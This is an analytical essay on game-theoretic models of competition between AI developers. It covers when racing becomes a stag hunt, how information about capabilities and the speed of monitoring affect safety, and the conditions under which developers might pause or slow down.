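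*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* extends the argument to companies, starting with an example about nuclear weapons. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build, and a country with the only bomb can take 2 from its rival. A lone builder gains 1, a country that abstains alone loses 2, and each loses 1 if both build, so each does better to build whatever the other does. The payoffs for using the bombs are different. If both countries refrain, neither loses anything. A country that strikes first loses 2 to retaliation, each loses 4 if both strike, and a country that refrains while the other strikes loses 5. Each would therefore rather refrain if it expects the other to refrain, and strike if it expects the other to strike. The paper argues that the AI race resembles this second game, because superintelligence may destroy whoever builds it.

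In the essay's model, nothing happens if neither side builds, and both get 0. A side that wins and keeps control of its AI gets W, and the other side gets −W. If the winner loses control, both get D, a large negative number. A lone racer always wins, and two racers have equal chances. If q is the chance that the winner loses control, a lone racer expects (1 − q)W − q|D|, compared with 0 from pausing together. Racing alone stops being attractive when these are equal, which gives a crossing point of

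q* = W / (W + |D|)

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below q* and a stag hunt above it. This threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad.

The table gives developer A's payoffs when W is 10 and D is −90. The last column shows how confident A must be that B will pause if pausing is to be A's better choice.

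| Believed chance of disaster | Both pause | A races alone | A pauses alone | Both race | Game | Confidence A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 5 | −14 | −4.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | Never enough |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −18 | −9 | Crossing point | 100% |
| 15% | 0 | −5 | −22 | −13.5 | Stag hunt | 63% |
| 20% | 0 | −10 | −26 | −18 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 40% | 0 | −30 | −42 | −36 | Stag hunt | 17% |

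Just past the crossing point, A needs almost complete trust in B. The required confidence falls to one half only when the believed chance of disaster reaches about 18 percent. Between 10 and 18 percent, the developers are in a stag hunt, but a developer with no idea what its rival will do should still race.

Several leaders may be in or near this range. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10 percent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said the chance is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that estimates of overall risk allow for the possibility that countries coordinate, so the risk from an unrestrained race is presumably higher.

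The essay is right that the crossing point does not depend on how bad it is to lose. But the more a developer fears losing, the more it needs to trust its rival to hold back. At a 20 percent chance of disaster, A would need to be 80 percent confident that B will hold back, instead of 44 percent, if it thought losing to B was as bad as disaster. Ash's worry therefore does not turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make cooperation much harder.

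A commenter on the essay objected that winning might be at least as good as disaster would be bad. A leader who hopes that superintelligence will cure ageing could see the race as a choice between dying in a few decades and living almost forever. If W equalled |D|, the crossing point would be 50 percent, close to what Ash claimed. But a developer that breaks an agreement may not win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that states might value winning at most 1.5 times as much as cooperating. With a 10 percent chance of disaster, defecting would then make sense for a state only if its odds of winning were at least about 3 to 1.

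A more serious difficulty is that a bigger disaster does not deter a developer that thinks the race will happen anyway. If B is racing, A gains 10(1 − q) by racing too, whatever the value of D. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly argues that when a developer compares deploying AGI first with letting its rival go first, a catastrophe that hits everyone cancels out. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing companies and finds that beyond a critical market size they race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for them. Warnings about the danger can therefore fail unless they also persuade each developer that the others might stop.

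This cancellation depends on a second racer adding no danger. Suppose each racing developer has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If both race, the total chance is 36 percent, and A gets −32.4. If A paused while B raced, it would get −26, so A should pause whatever B does. With the payoffs in the table, this holds whenever the chance per developer is above about 11 percent. The essay calls this game Harmony and acknowledges that it becomes possible if a loser's AI can also cause a disaster. Gan's model, in which a catastrophe can start with any developer, is closer to this case. So a developer deciding whether to follow a rival needs to know how much danger it would add by racing, as well as how dangerous the race already is.

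Developers are also rarely equally advanced. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states and finds prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and harmony games, but also cases in which the leader would pause and the laggard would race to overtake it. In those cases, assuring the laggard that the leader has stopped would only encourage it to race.

### Could the leaders simply agree?

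In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, observes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge danger while racing to build it. They are rich, powerful and unusually good at getting their way. Grace doubts that, if they talked and decided they wanted to pause together, they would fail to win over the other necessary people or work out how to police the pause. One of those people is the leader of China, and Grace asks what exactly stops them from approaching him.

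Five days earlier, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) had argued that people can race without a good reason to. Grace imagines cities that each hurry to drag a wooden horse through their own gates before their enemies do the same. The horses might contain treasure or enemy soldiers. Seeing other cities pull in their horses does not show that pulling in one's own is wise.

Readers of *An easy coordination problem?* offered several reasons why the leaders might not agree. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis may keep their positions only as long as their companies keep making progress. Chief executives also control their companies less than they suggest, so an agreement between the four leaders might not bind their companies. Leaders may also overestimate their own chances of winning, as governments have often done before wars.

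One reader suggested that two developers might reject a compromise that gave each half of the world's resources. Each would instead take a 49 percent chance of getting everything, with a 2 percent chance that the world ends. A developer that valued resources in proportion to their amount would choose the compromise, since the gamble's expected share is only 49 percent. To prefer the gamble, it would have to value all of the resources more than twice as much as half of them. Some founders may have such preferences, but the structure of the race doesn't require them.

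The same reader imagined that Anthropic was almost certain xAI would lose control of a superintelligence, and asked whether Anthropic should race even at a 50 percent risk of losing control itself. If we use the payoffs in the table and treat disaster at xAI as certain, Anthropic would get −65 by racing against xAI and −90 by pausing alone. But if xAI paused, Anthropic would get 0 by pausing too and −40 by racing. So distrust of a rival's safety work is a reason not to pause alone, and an even stronger reason to want a joint pause.

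Grace's argument is strongest against the idea that the leaders cannot reach one another or settle the practical details. It does not show that they would all prefer a joint pause to winning. A developer's public statement that it would slow down if others did is weak evidence of that preference, because a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down.

### When developers disagree about the danger

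Suppose the payoffs are those in the table, and developer A puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent while B puts it at 20 percent. A will race whatever B does. If B knows this, it will race too, even though its expected payoff is −18 and it would have paused with a rival that shared its view. In this model, the less worried developer determines whether both race.

Now suppose both put the chance at 20 percent, but each is 60 percent confident that the other puts it at 5 percent. Each can then be at most 40 percent confident that the other will pause, which is less than the 44 percent it needs. So both race, even though they could have stopped if their estimates had been common knowledge.

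A few optimists can have a disproportionately large effect. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that almost certainly both prefer not to arm, but do not know each other's preferences. In the model, even a tiny chance that the other side would arm regardless can make an arms race certain.

The payoffs in the table show how this can happen. Suppose each developer's estimate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 9 and 19 percent, and each knows only its own. A developer with an estimate below 10 percent races whatever its rival does, and the rival has a one in ten chance of being such a developer. So no developer can be more than 90 percent sure that its rival will pause, and a developer with an estimate below 11 percent would need to be surer than that to pause itself. Those developers therefore race too, which raises the chance of facing a racer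 to 20 percent. Repeating the argument raises it to 32, 50, 92 and finally 100 percent. Everyone races, even though nine in ten developers would have paused if they had been sure their rival would.

The outcome depends on how many developers are close to the margin. If estimates were spread evenly from 5 to 55 percent, one in ten would again be below 10 percent. But the argument would stop at about 11.3 percent, and seven in eight developers could still pause. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) gives conditions under which this kind of uncertainty leaves only one equilibrium.

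*Arms Races and Negotiations* also shows that if states determined to arm are rare enough, messages that are free to send and impossible to check can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. But determined racers have reason to lie. In the table, a developer that puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent gets 5 if it persuades its rival to pause and −4.5 if it does not.

Changing the payoffs a little can also make assurance possible. In the example with estimates between 9 and 19 percent, the most optimistic developer expects to gain only 1 by racing alone. A penalty slightly larger than that, about a tenth of the prize, would leave no developer determined to race whatever its rival did. They could still all race out of mutual fear, but none would have a reason to race if it were sure that the others would pause.

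## Does knowing how far rivals have got make the race more dangerous?

In a stag hunt, developers benefit from common knowledge that each would pause if the others did. Common knowledge of each developer's capabilities may instead do harm. A developer that sees a rival close behind may cut back its safety work to stay ahead, and the rival may cut back its own to overtake it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled this worry in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016). They were surprised to find that danger tends to grow as developers learn more about capabilities, even their own. Several later studies extended the model.

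### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, each developer has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and other resources. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions take time, so a developer's score in the race is c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. If the winner chose safety level s, its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

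Capability and safety are measured on the same scale. A developer that goes from complete precautions to none adds 1 to its score, so a lead of 0.2 is a fifth of what a fully careful rival could gain by dropping all precautions.

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) value a safe victory at 1 for the winner and a disaster at 0 for everyone. They value a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is a number between 0 and 1 called enmity. If enmity is 0.4, a developer regards a rival's safe victory as 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

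Enmity in this sense is the loss from coming second divided by the loss from disaster, both measured from the value of winning. In the earlier example, with payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for disaster, the loss from coming second is 20 and the loss from disaster is 100, so enmity is 0.2. A developer that fears disaster far more than defeat has low enmity, however much it dislikes its rivals. But no developer in the model can pause. Someone always builds the AI, and developers choose only how carefully to race.

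### When everyone can see the lead

Suppose that all capabilities are common knowledge and developer A is ahead of developer B by Δ. If A chooses safety s, B can draw level by choosing s − Δ. By going very slightly lower, B wins and can expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If B lets A win, it can expect s(1 − e). The two are equal when

s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives s = Δ/e

In equilibrium, A wins with a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, or 1, whichever is smaller. If A is more careful than this, B gains by cutting its own safety enough to overtake A. If A is less careful, B would rather lose, so A can take more precautions and still win.

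With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, A's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If A tried a safety level of 0.6, B could win with a level slightly below 0.4. B's expected payoff would then be almost 0.4, compared with 0.3 from losing. A would have to lower its safety level in response, and the two would keep undercutting each other until A reached 0.4. At that point B expects 0.2 whether it wins or loses, so it has no reason to go lower.

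With a lead of 0.4, A could adopt a safety level of 0.8, which would reduce the chance of disaster to 20 percent. A lead of 0.5 would remove the danger. If the two are exactly level and there is any enmity at all between them, they abandon all precautions and disaster is certain.

When enmity is lower, the same lead supports a higher level of safety. Bova and colleagues study a pledge by all developers to give part of the winner's profits to good causes, which gives them less to compete for. Suppose that enmity is 0.5, the developers pledge half the prize, and each regards a donated prize as 20 percent as bad as disaster. Effective enmity then falls to about 0.28, and a lead of 0.2 supports a safety level of 0.72 instead of 0.4. The pledge is hard to trust, however, because a company that had just won such a race might be powerful enough to avoid paying.

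### Three levels of knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues compare the case in which developers know each other's capabilities with two others, one in which they know only their own and one in which they know nobody's, including their own. The model draws each capability at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. When µ is high, the gaps in capability between developers tend to be large compared with what any of them can gain by cutting corners.

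If n developers know nothing, they all choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. A developer that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the developer would have won anyway. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), again with a maximum of 1.

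A developer that knows only its own capability x chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), where n is the number of developers and e is the enmity between them. With two developers and enmity of 0.5, a developer with a capability of 1.2 chooses a safety level of 0.8, and one with a capability of 0.3 chooses 0.2. The developer with a capability of 0.3 wins only if its rival's capability is even lower, so extra precautions would seldom benefit it.

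The table applies the paper's formulas to a few cases and gives the average chance of disaster.

| Developers | Enmity | µ | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% | 86% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

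In every row of the table, the race is safest when developers have no information. A developer that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting corners would win it the race, so it takes moderate precautions. With more information, some developers learn that they have to cut corners to have a chance of winning. Others learn that they can worry less about the race and take more precautions, but a developer already taking complete precautions can't become any safer.

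The other two columns are harder to rank. When developers know only their own capability, a reckless developer wins only if all its rivals are weak too, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. When capabilities are public, the leader is reckless whenever the runner-up is close behind, and the chance of this falls much more slowly. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous when µ is high. But when µ and enmity are both low, it can be safer, as in the third and fourth rows. Many developers are then weak enough to be reckless if they know only their own capability, and some would stop being reckless if they saw that they had no chance of winning. The claim in the paper's abstract that danger increases the more teams know about one another therefore doesn't hold in every case.

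More competitors make the race more dangerous when capabilities are public, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. When developers know only their own capability and µ is high, more competitors can make the race safer, because at least one is likely to be strong enough to win carefully. That is why the risk falls from 3 to 1 percent between the last two rows. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, as Gan summarizes it, splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources toward speed, with no such exception.

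The first of the three settings may have suited 2013, when, as the paper argued, organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Frontier developers in 2026 test their own models constantly, so their practical question is whether to move from the second setting to the third. The model gives no general answer. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to share more when µ and enmity are low and to keep their knowledge to themselves otherwise. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust an agreement would need.

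### When luck matters

The developer with the highest score always wins in *Racing to the Precipice*, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replace this certainty with a probability. Their players are two states racing for a dangerous military technology, with capability, safety and enmity defined as before. If A's score is higher than B's by d, then

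P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−md))

where exp is the exponential function and m is the decisiveness of the race. If m is 0, the result is a coin toss. As m grows without limit, the model turns into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

The change matters most when the two sides are level. Suppose A and B are equally capable and equally careful. For each small unit of safety A gives up, its chance of winning rises by m/4 units, each worth se. A also loses 1/2, because it would have won half the time anyway and now does so less safely. The gain equals the loss at s = 2/(me). If that value is above 1, s is 1. The table shows the results for an enmity of 0.5.

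| Decisiveness m | Chance of winning when 0.2 ahead on score | Chance of disaster when capabilities are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 0% |
| 5 | 73% | 20% |
| 10 | 88% | 60% |
| 20 | 98% | 80% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% |

The older model predicts certain disaster for evenly matched rivals only because it assumes that the smallest advantage decides the race. If luck plays even a moderate part, cutting corners improves a developer's chance of winning too little to justify the danger.

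Emery-Xu and colleagues confirm that, averaged over all possible capabilities, states are at least as safe knowing nothing as knowing only their own capability. But public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, this happens only when m is above about 6, where a score advantage of 0.2 gives a 77 percent chance of winning. Below that, publishing capabilities makes the race safer than keeping them private. As luck becomes more important, close rivals quickly restore their precautions, whereas weak states that don't know their rivals' capabilities keep taking risks.

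Nobody has measured m for frontier AI. According to the paper, it should be high when a technology builds on an existing one and researchers know what they need to do next, and low in a new field. Developers that expect more compute to bring better models probably see their race as fairly decisive. But DeepSeek's quick response to OpenAI's o1 suggests that greater resources do not guarantee much of a lead. The best available clue to m, according to the paper, is participants' own confidence. Exaggerated claims about rapid progress could therefore make a race more dangerous by persuading everyone that small leads are decisive.

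### Evidence from earlier races

The atomic bomb project shows how decisiveness can rise. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much better idea of what a bomb required. The United States spent heavily on building one and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

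Emery-Xu and colleagues also give an example of each combination of a small or large gap and public or private knowledge of it. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, everyone could see that it was slightly ahead. President Eisenhower, who had not made speed a priority, pushed the American programme forward, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa concealed its nuclear weapons programme, assembled its first bomb in 1979 and did not set off a race with its rivals. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the fourth example, American officials tried to close the supposed missile gap of the late 1950s by building missiles quickly.

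These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, since other races might fit it less well. The missile gap is also an awkward example, because Soviet boasting helped create the false belief that it existed. In the model, states can be ignorant of a rival's capability, but nobody can deceive them about it. Credible disclosure might have calmed the missile race, but it would have done so by correcting a false belief rather than by filling a gap in knowledge.

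### When developers choose what to reveal

Evidence that an AI model is dangerous should make everyone more careful. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, it makes disaster look worse compared with losing, which lowers enmity. But the same evidence often suggests that the developer has built something powerful.

Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a developer that finds proof of a dangerous capability and decides whether to publish a warning. A warning lets defenders protect themselves, for example by patching vulnerable software. But a rival also sees it and infers that the developer may have made a breakthrough. The rival may then bring forward its next big investment if it thinks it can still catch up, but the news discourages it if the lead looks insurmountable.

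The most advanced developers have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they more often keep quiet about hazards they find. In one of Ding's numerical examples, 18 percent of advanced developers that find a hazard publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. The warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly. If a developer's only reward for a warning is a lower chance of an accident, warnings always reduce risk in the model, because the developer stays silent when a warning would not. However, paying developers to publish can leave everyone less safe. When Ding adds a channel to defenders that the rival cannot see, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk grows more than sixfold.

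Ding's opening example is Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos in April 2026. Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing", which is roughly how a rival in Ding's model would read it. We can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence of such a reaction in mathematics, where OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. That race was for prestige and posed no obvious danger, but it shows how fast a developer can react to news of a rival's progress.

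### Where the models may mislead

All these models assume that precautions only reduce a developer's chance of winning the race. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that developers may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. Customers will not pay for an AI agent that ignores instructions or deletes their files. If so, every developer would maintain some minimum level of safety, even when rivals were equally advanced. This objection is convincing for everyday reliability but weaker for precautions against rare catastrophes, because customers may never notice those precautions.

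The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster errs in the other direction, by understating the risk. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs risky tests too. Weak states then become more careful, because they can cause a disaster even if they lose. But each state bears all the lost speed from its own precautions and gets only part of the benefit, and the overall risk rises. Suppose enmity is 0.9 and two states that know nothing about capabilities would choose a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's precautions counted. They would choose 0.44 if the loser's precautions counted equally.

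Models also differ on whether a close race is the most dangerous kind. Roussel and colleagues agree with Armstrong and colleagues that the temptation to race is strongest near parity, and conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium easier to sustain. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a moderately hostile laggard does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, but between bitter enemies a wide gap is more dangerous than a narrow one. In a forum post about their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own. They also point out that leading AI companies had kept investing in safety while publishing their capabilities, which the older model would not predict.

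A more basic problem is that each side in the model chooses its precautions once and cannot change them after seeing what the other does. Real developers can make their caution depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. In February 2026 it replaced this policy, mainly because it feared falling behind less careful rivals, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under its revised *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic will delay development as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable models. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

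That resembles the equation s = Δ/e, in which safety depends on the lead. But Anthropic also promises that if it has strong evidence that all developers at the frontier have contained the risk, it will match its competitors' safety measures, delaying if necessary. Both promises depend on knowing where rivals stand, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the promises apply. A developer with such a policy might race only because it could not see that it was ahead. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise find that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain when companies can respond to one another over time.

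## Will rivals stop or slow down if each can watch the other?

In two 2026 models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, developers can watch each other and respond, unlike those in *Racing to the Precipice*. A developer can therefore base its decision to stop on whether its rival has stopped. If it knows its rival is watching, it can also stop first and hope the rival follows.

Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) discuss this remark and ask why developers that feel this way might still fail to stop.

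### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* models two identical developers that advance at the same constant speed and can't restart once they stop. The hazard rate, which is the risk of disaster at any moment, depends on the frontier, the capability of whichever developer is further ahead, and never falls as the frontier advances. It drops to zero once both developers have stopped, because in this model only development is dangerous. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A developer that stops keeps earning money from its existing models, but if its rival carries on, it loses customers and still faces the risk of disaster.

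Fudenberg and Koh first assume that each developer sees immediately when the other stops (perfect monitoring) and that it is common knowledge that both are rational. They prove that in every equilibrium the frontier stops between two points. The lower point is where a monopolist, meaning a developer whose rival never started, would stop. The upper point, the ceiling, is where a developer would stop if it always assumed that its rival would advance no further. That assumption overstates the profit from continuing, so such a developer stops only when the danger is high.

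The proof that nobody passes the ceiling works backwards from what a lone developer would do. Suppose A and B both reach the ceiling. If A stops, B is developing alone, so it prefers to stop too and does so at once. A can foresee this, so it knows that it can end the danger by stopping. If A continued, it could at best earn the profit of a developer whose rival stands still, which no longer justifies the risk at the ceiling. A therefore stops, and B follows.

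The argument also works for more than two developers. Each one that stops knows the others will see it stop and can reason the same way about whoever is left. But each extra developer adds steps to the reasoning, and every step depends on what developers know about one another's knowledge.

### Where the ceiling lies

Suppose a developer with capability x, whose rival has capability y, earns

e<sup>0.3x</sup> × e<sup>γx</sup> / (e<sup>γx</sup> + e<sup>γy</sup>)

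The first part grows with the developer's own capability. The rest is its share of the market, and γ measures how strongly that share depends on being ahead. The hazard rate is 0.2e<sup>0.4x</sup>, where x is the frontier's capability level. One unit of capability is the progress a developer makes in one unit of time.

When the two are level, a small advance by one of them raises its profit at a rate of 0.3 + γ/2. The ceiling T is the point at which the hazard rate catches up with this figure:

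T = ln((0.3 + γ/2) / 0.2) / 0.4

| Share sensitivity γ | Monopolist's stopping point | Ceiling | Chance of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 58% |
| 1 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |

The technology is equally dangerous in all three rows. In the first row, each developer gets half the market whatever it does, and the frontier stops at 1.0. In the third row, each can win customers from the other by moving ahead, and Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which both continue to the ceiling of 3.5. If γ is above about 1.8, the developers may instead stop at different times, both below the ceiling.

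If the two developers could commit to a common stopping point, they would choose 1.0 in every row, because advancing together leaves their market shares unchanged. With γ at 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, each developer's expected future profits would then be worth about 10.5 times its initial profit per unit of time, compared with 10 times if neither had begun and about 7.3 times if both go on to the ceiling. So perfect monitoring and common knowledge keep the developers from racing until disaster strikes, but both still end up worse off than if they had never raced.

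Whether monitoring leads the developers to stop depends on how far the frontier has advanced. When the frontier is between 1.0 and 3.5, they are in something like a prisoner's dilemma. Each would continue even if it were certain that the other had stopped, so being able to watch each other doesn't solve the problem. Beyond 3.5 they are in a stag hunt, where each wants to stop if the other does, and monitoring is enough to solve that.

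### When news of a stop arrives late

In practice, a developer may take months to discover that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the news arrives after a random detection lag. Until it does, the developer that stopped falls further behind a rival that is still adding to the danger. The rival, having heard nothing, cannot tell whether the other developer is still racing or has already stopped.

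They illustrate this with a simpler example, in which the hazard rate is constant and high enough that each developer would stop immediately if it were sure the other would. Let a be the rate at which a developer's own progress raises its profit, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, h the hazard rate and r the discount rate. Stopping first is better than racing forever only if the average detection lag is shorter than

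(h − a + b) / (ra)

Fudenberg and Koh set a at 0.5, b at 0.25, the hazard rate h at 1 and the discount rate r at 0.1. If we measure time in years, this means a 63 percent chance of disaster in the first year of racing, and the longest lag developers can tolerate is 15 years. The limit is this long because a joint stop would be worth ten years' profit and racing forever is worth little more than one year's profit, so even a slim chance of surviving until the rival notices is worth taking. With a hazard rate of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.4 years. Developers can tolerate less delay when they are more impatient or when their own progress brings in more extra profit, and more delay when the technology is more dangerous.

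If detection is slower than this, racing until disaster can be an equilibrium, because neither developer gains by stopping alone. Equilibria in which both stop also exist, so the outcome depends on what each developer expects the other to do.

With faster detection, both developers stop eventually in every equilibrium of this example. But each would rather stop second, because whoever stops last has the more capable models. Each therefore holds out in the hope that the other will stop first, a war of attrition in which the frontier overshoots the ceiling.

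Fudenberg and Koh show that if detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot is at most of the same order as the average lag. If the average lag is one month in their example with a hazard rate of 1, outlasting the rival is worth roughly 0.6 of a year's profit, and each month of joint racing costs about the same. Holding out therefore makes sense only if the rival is likely to give in within a month or so. The general result requires an upper limit on the hazard rate, among other conditions.

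### When a rival might never stop

The model so far assumes that each developer is certain its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh now allow for a chance that the rival is a type that never stops, whatever it sees. A real developer might behave like this if it dismissed the danger entirely or if its owner refused to consider stopping. A developer's trust in its rival is the probability it assigns to that rival being rational.

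Two rational developers can coordinate by both stopping on an agreed date, or by one stopping first and counting on the other to follow. Under the first plan, a developer may be tempted to carry on past the date until it has proof that its rival has stopped. Under the second, one developer has to go first and wait for its rival to notice. Faster detection undermines the first plan because a developer loses less by waiting for proof, but it supports the second because the rival responds sooner.

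The case with a hazard rate of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.5 shows both effects. A developer that stops when its rival never will loses 0.44 of a year's profit compared with racing forever. If trust is 75 percent, the odds are three to one that the rival is rational, so a developer should risk stopping alone only if it gains at least a third of 0.44, or about 0.15, when the rival is rational. The table gives the relevant amounts in years of current profit, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.

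| Average detection lag | Cost of waiting for proof if the rival has stopped | Gain from stopping first if the rival is rational | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.18 | −0.10 | They may stop together or race forever |
| 1 year | 0.13 | 0.10 | They race forever |
| 6 months | 0.08 | 0.32 | They probably stop, one after the other |

With a lag of two years, a developer loses more than 0.15 by waiting for proof, so each is willing to stop on the agreed date. With a lag of one year, a developer loses little enough that waiting is worthwhile, but its rival would still respond too slowly if it stopped first. Neither plan works, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a lag of six months, a developer is better off stopping first, and the probability that two rational developers race forever is at most 21 percent in any equilibrium. With a lag of one month, it is at most 4 percent.

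Fudenberg and Koh describe the three outcomes as regions of middle, low and high trust. Trust of 75 percent can fall into any of the three, depending on the speed of detection. In their example, with a hazard rate of 1, the same reversal happens when trust is only about 8 percent. Once the average detection lag drops below 2.3 years, the plan to stop together no longer works, but stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the lag is below about seven months.

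Some trust is necessary even if detection is instant. With a hazard rate of 0.6, both developers race forever in every equilibrium if trust is below about 35 percent. With a hazard rate of 1, that threshold is about 5 percent, because more danger makes developers willing to gamble on a less trustworthy rival.

A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm if developers have agreed to stop on a fixed date. If they cannot make detection fast enough for one of them to stop first, they may need a way to bind themselves to the date, so that none of them can wait for proof that the others have stopped.

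### When developers can change speed

Most real proposals involve slowing down rather than stopping for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each developer choose any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Meanwhile safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is slower than full-speed development. It sets a safety threshold, the highest capability that anyone can develop without danger. If D is the distance of the frontier above the threshold, the hazard rate is

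λ(D) = 0 if D ≤ 0

λ(D) = λ<sub>0</sub> + φ(D) if D > 0

where λ<sub>0</sub> is a jump in danger as soon as the frontier passes the threshold, and φ(D) is an extra danger that starts at zero and may grow with distance. Unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, a pause does not end the danger immediately. Models above the threshold stay dangerous until safety research catches up with them.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a developer always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, two developers that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are a little above it, they pause. If one is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader chooses the speed that suits it best, which often means slowing down until they are level.

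Suppose that safety research moves at half the speed of full-speed development, and that the discount rate is 0.3 a year. Racing raises a developer's own profit by 20 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 10 percent. The hazard rate is constant above the threshold. Compared with pacing, racing then adds 10 percentage points a year to the growth of a developer's profit. If its rival also races, half of that gain disappears, so racing together adds only 5 points. These two figures divide the possible hazard rates into three regions:

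- If the hazard rate is below 5 percent a year, racing together is more profitable for both than pacing together. Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not.
- Between 5 and 10 percent, both developers would prefer to pace together, but a developer whose rival always races should race too. Racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above 10 percent, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. A leader does better by staying at the threshold for a while, even if its rival is racing.

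The boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where α is the growth in profit from a developer's own progress and β is the loss from its rival's progress. When the hazard rate rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, the constant rate that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

At a hazard rate of 9 percent, pacing together is worth 4 years' profit to each developer, and racing together is worth about 3.4. The developers can hold each other to a pace by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if monitoring is instant and the hazard rate is no higher than the upper boundary, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both developers prefer pacing to racing. If they start at the threshold and expect each other to pace, they need not face the dilemma in which both want restraint but cannot trust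 each other to keep it.

An early slowdown can succeed where a later one would fail, because developers who are further ahead of safety research must wait longer for it to catch up. With the same figures, two developers above the threshold will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 15 months. If catching up would take longer, each expects to lose more by waiting than it would gain from safe development afterwards, so they race.

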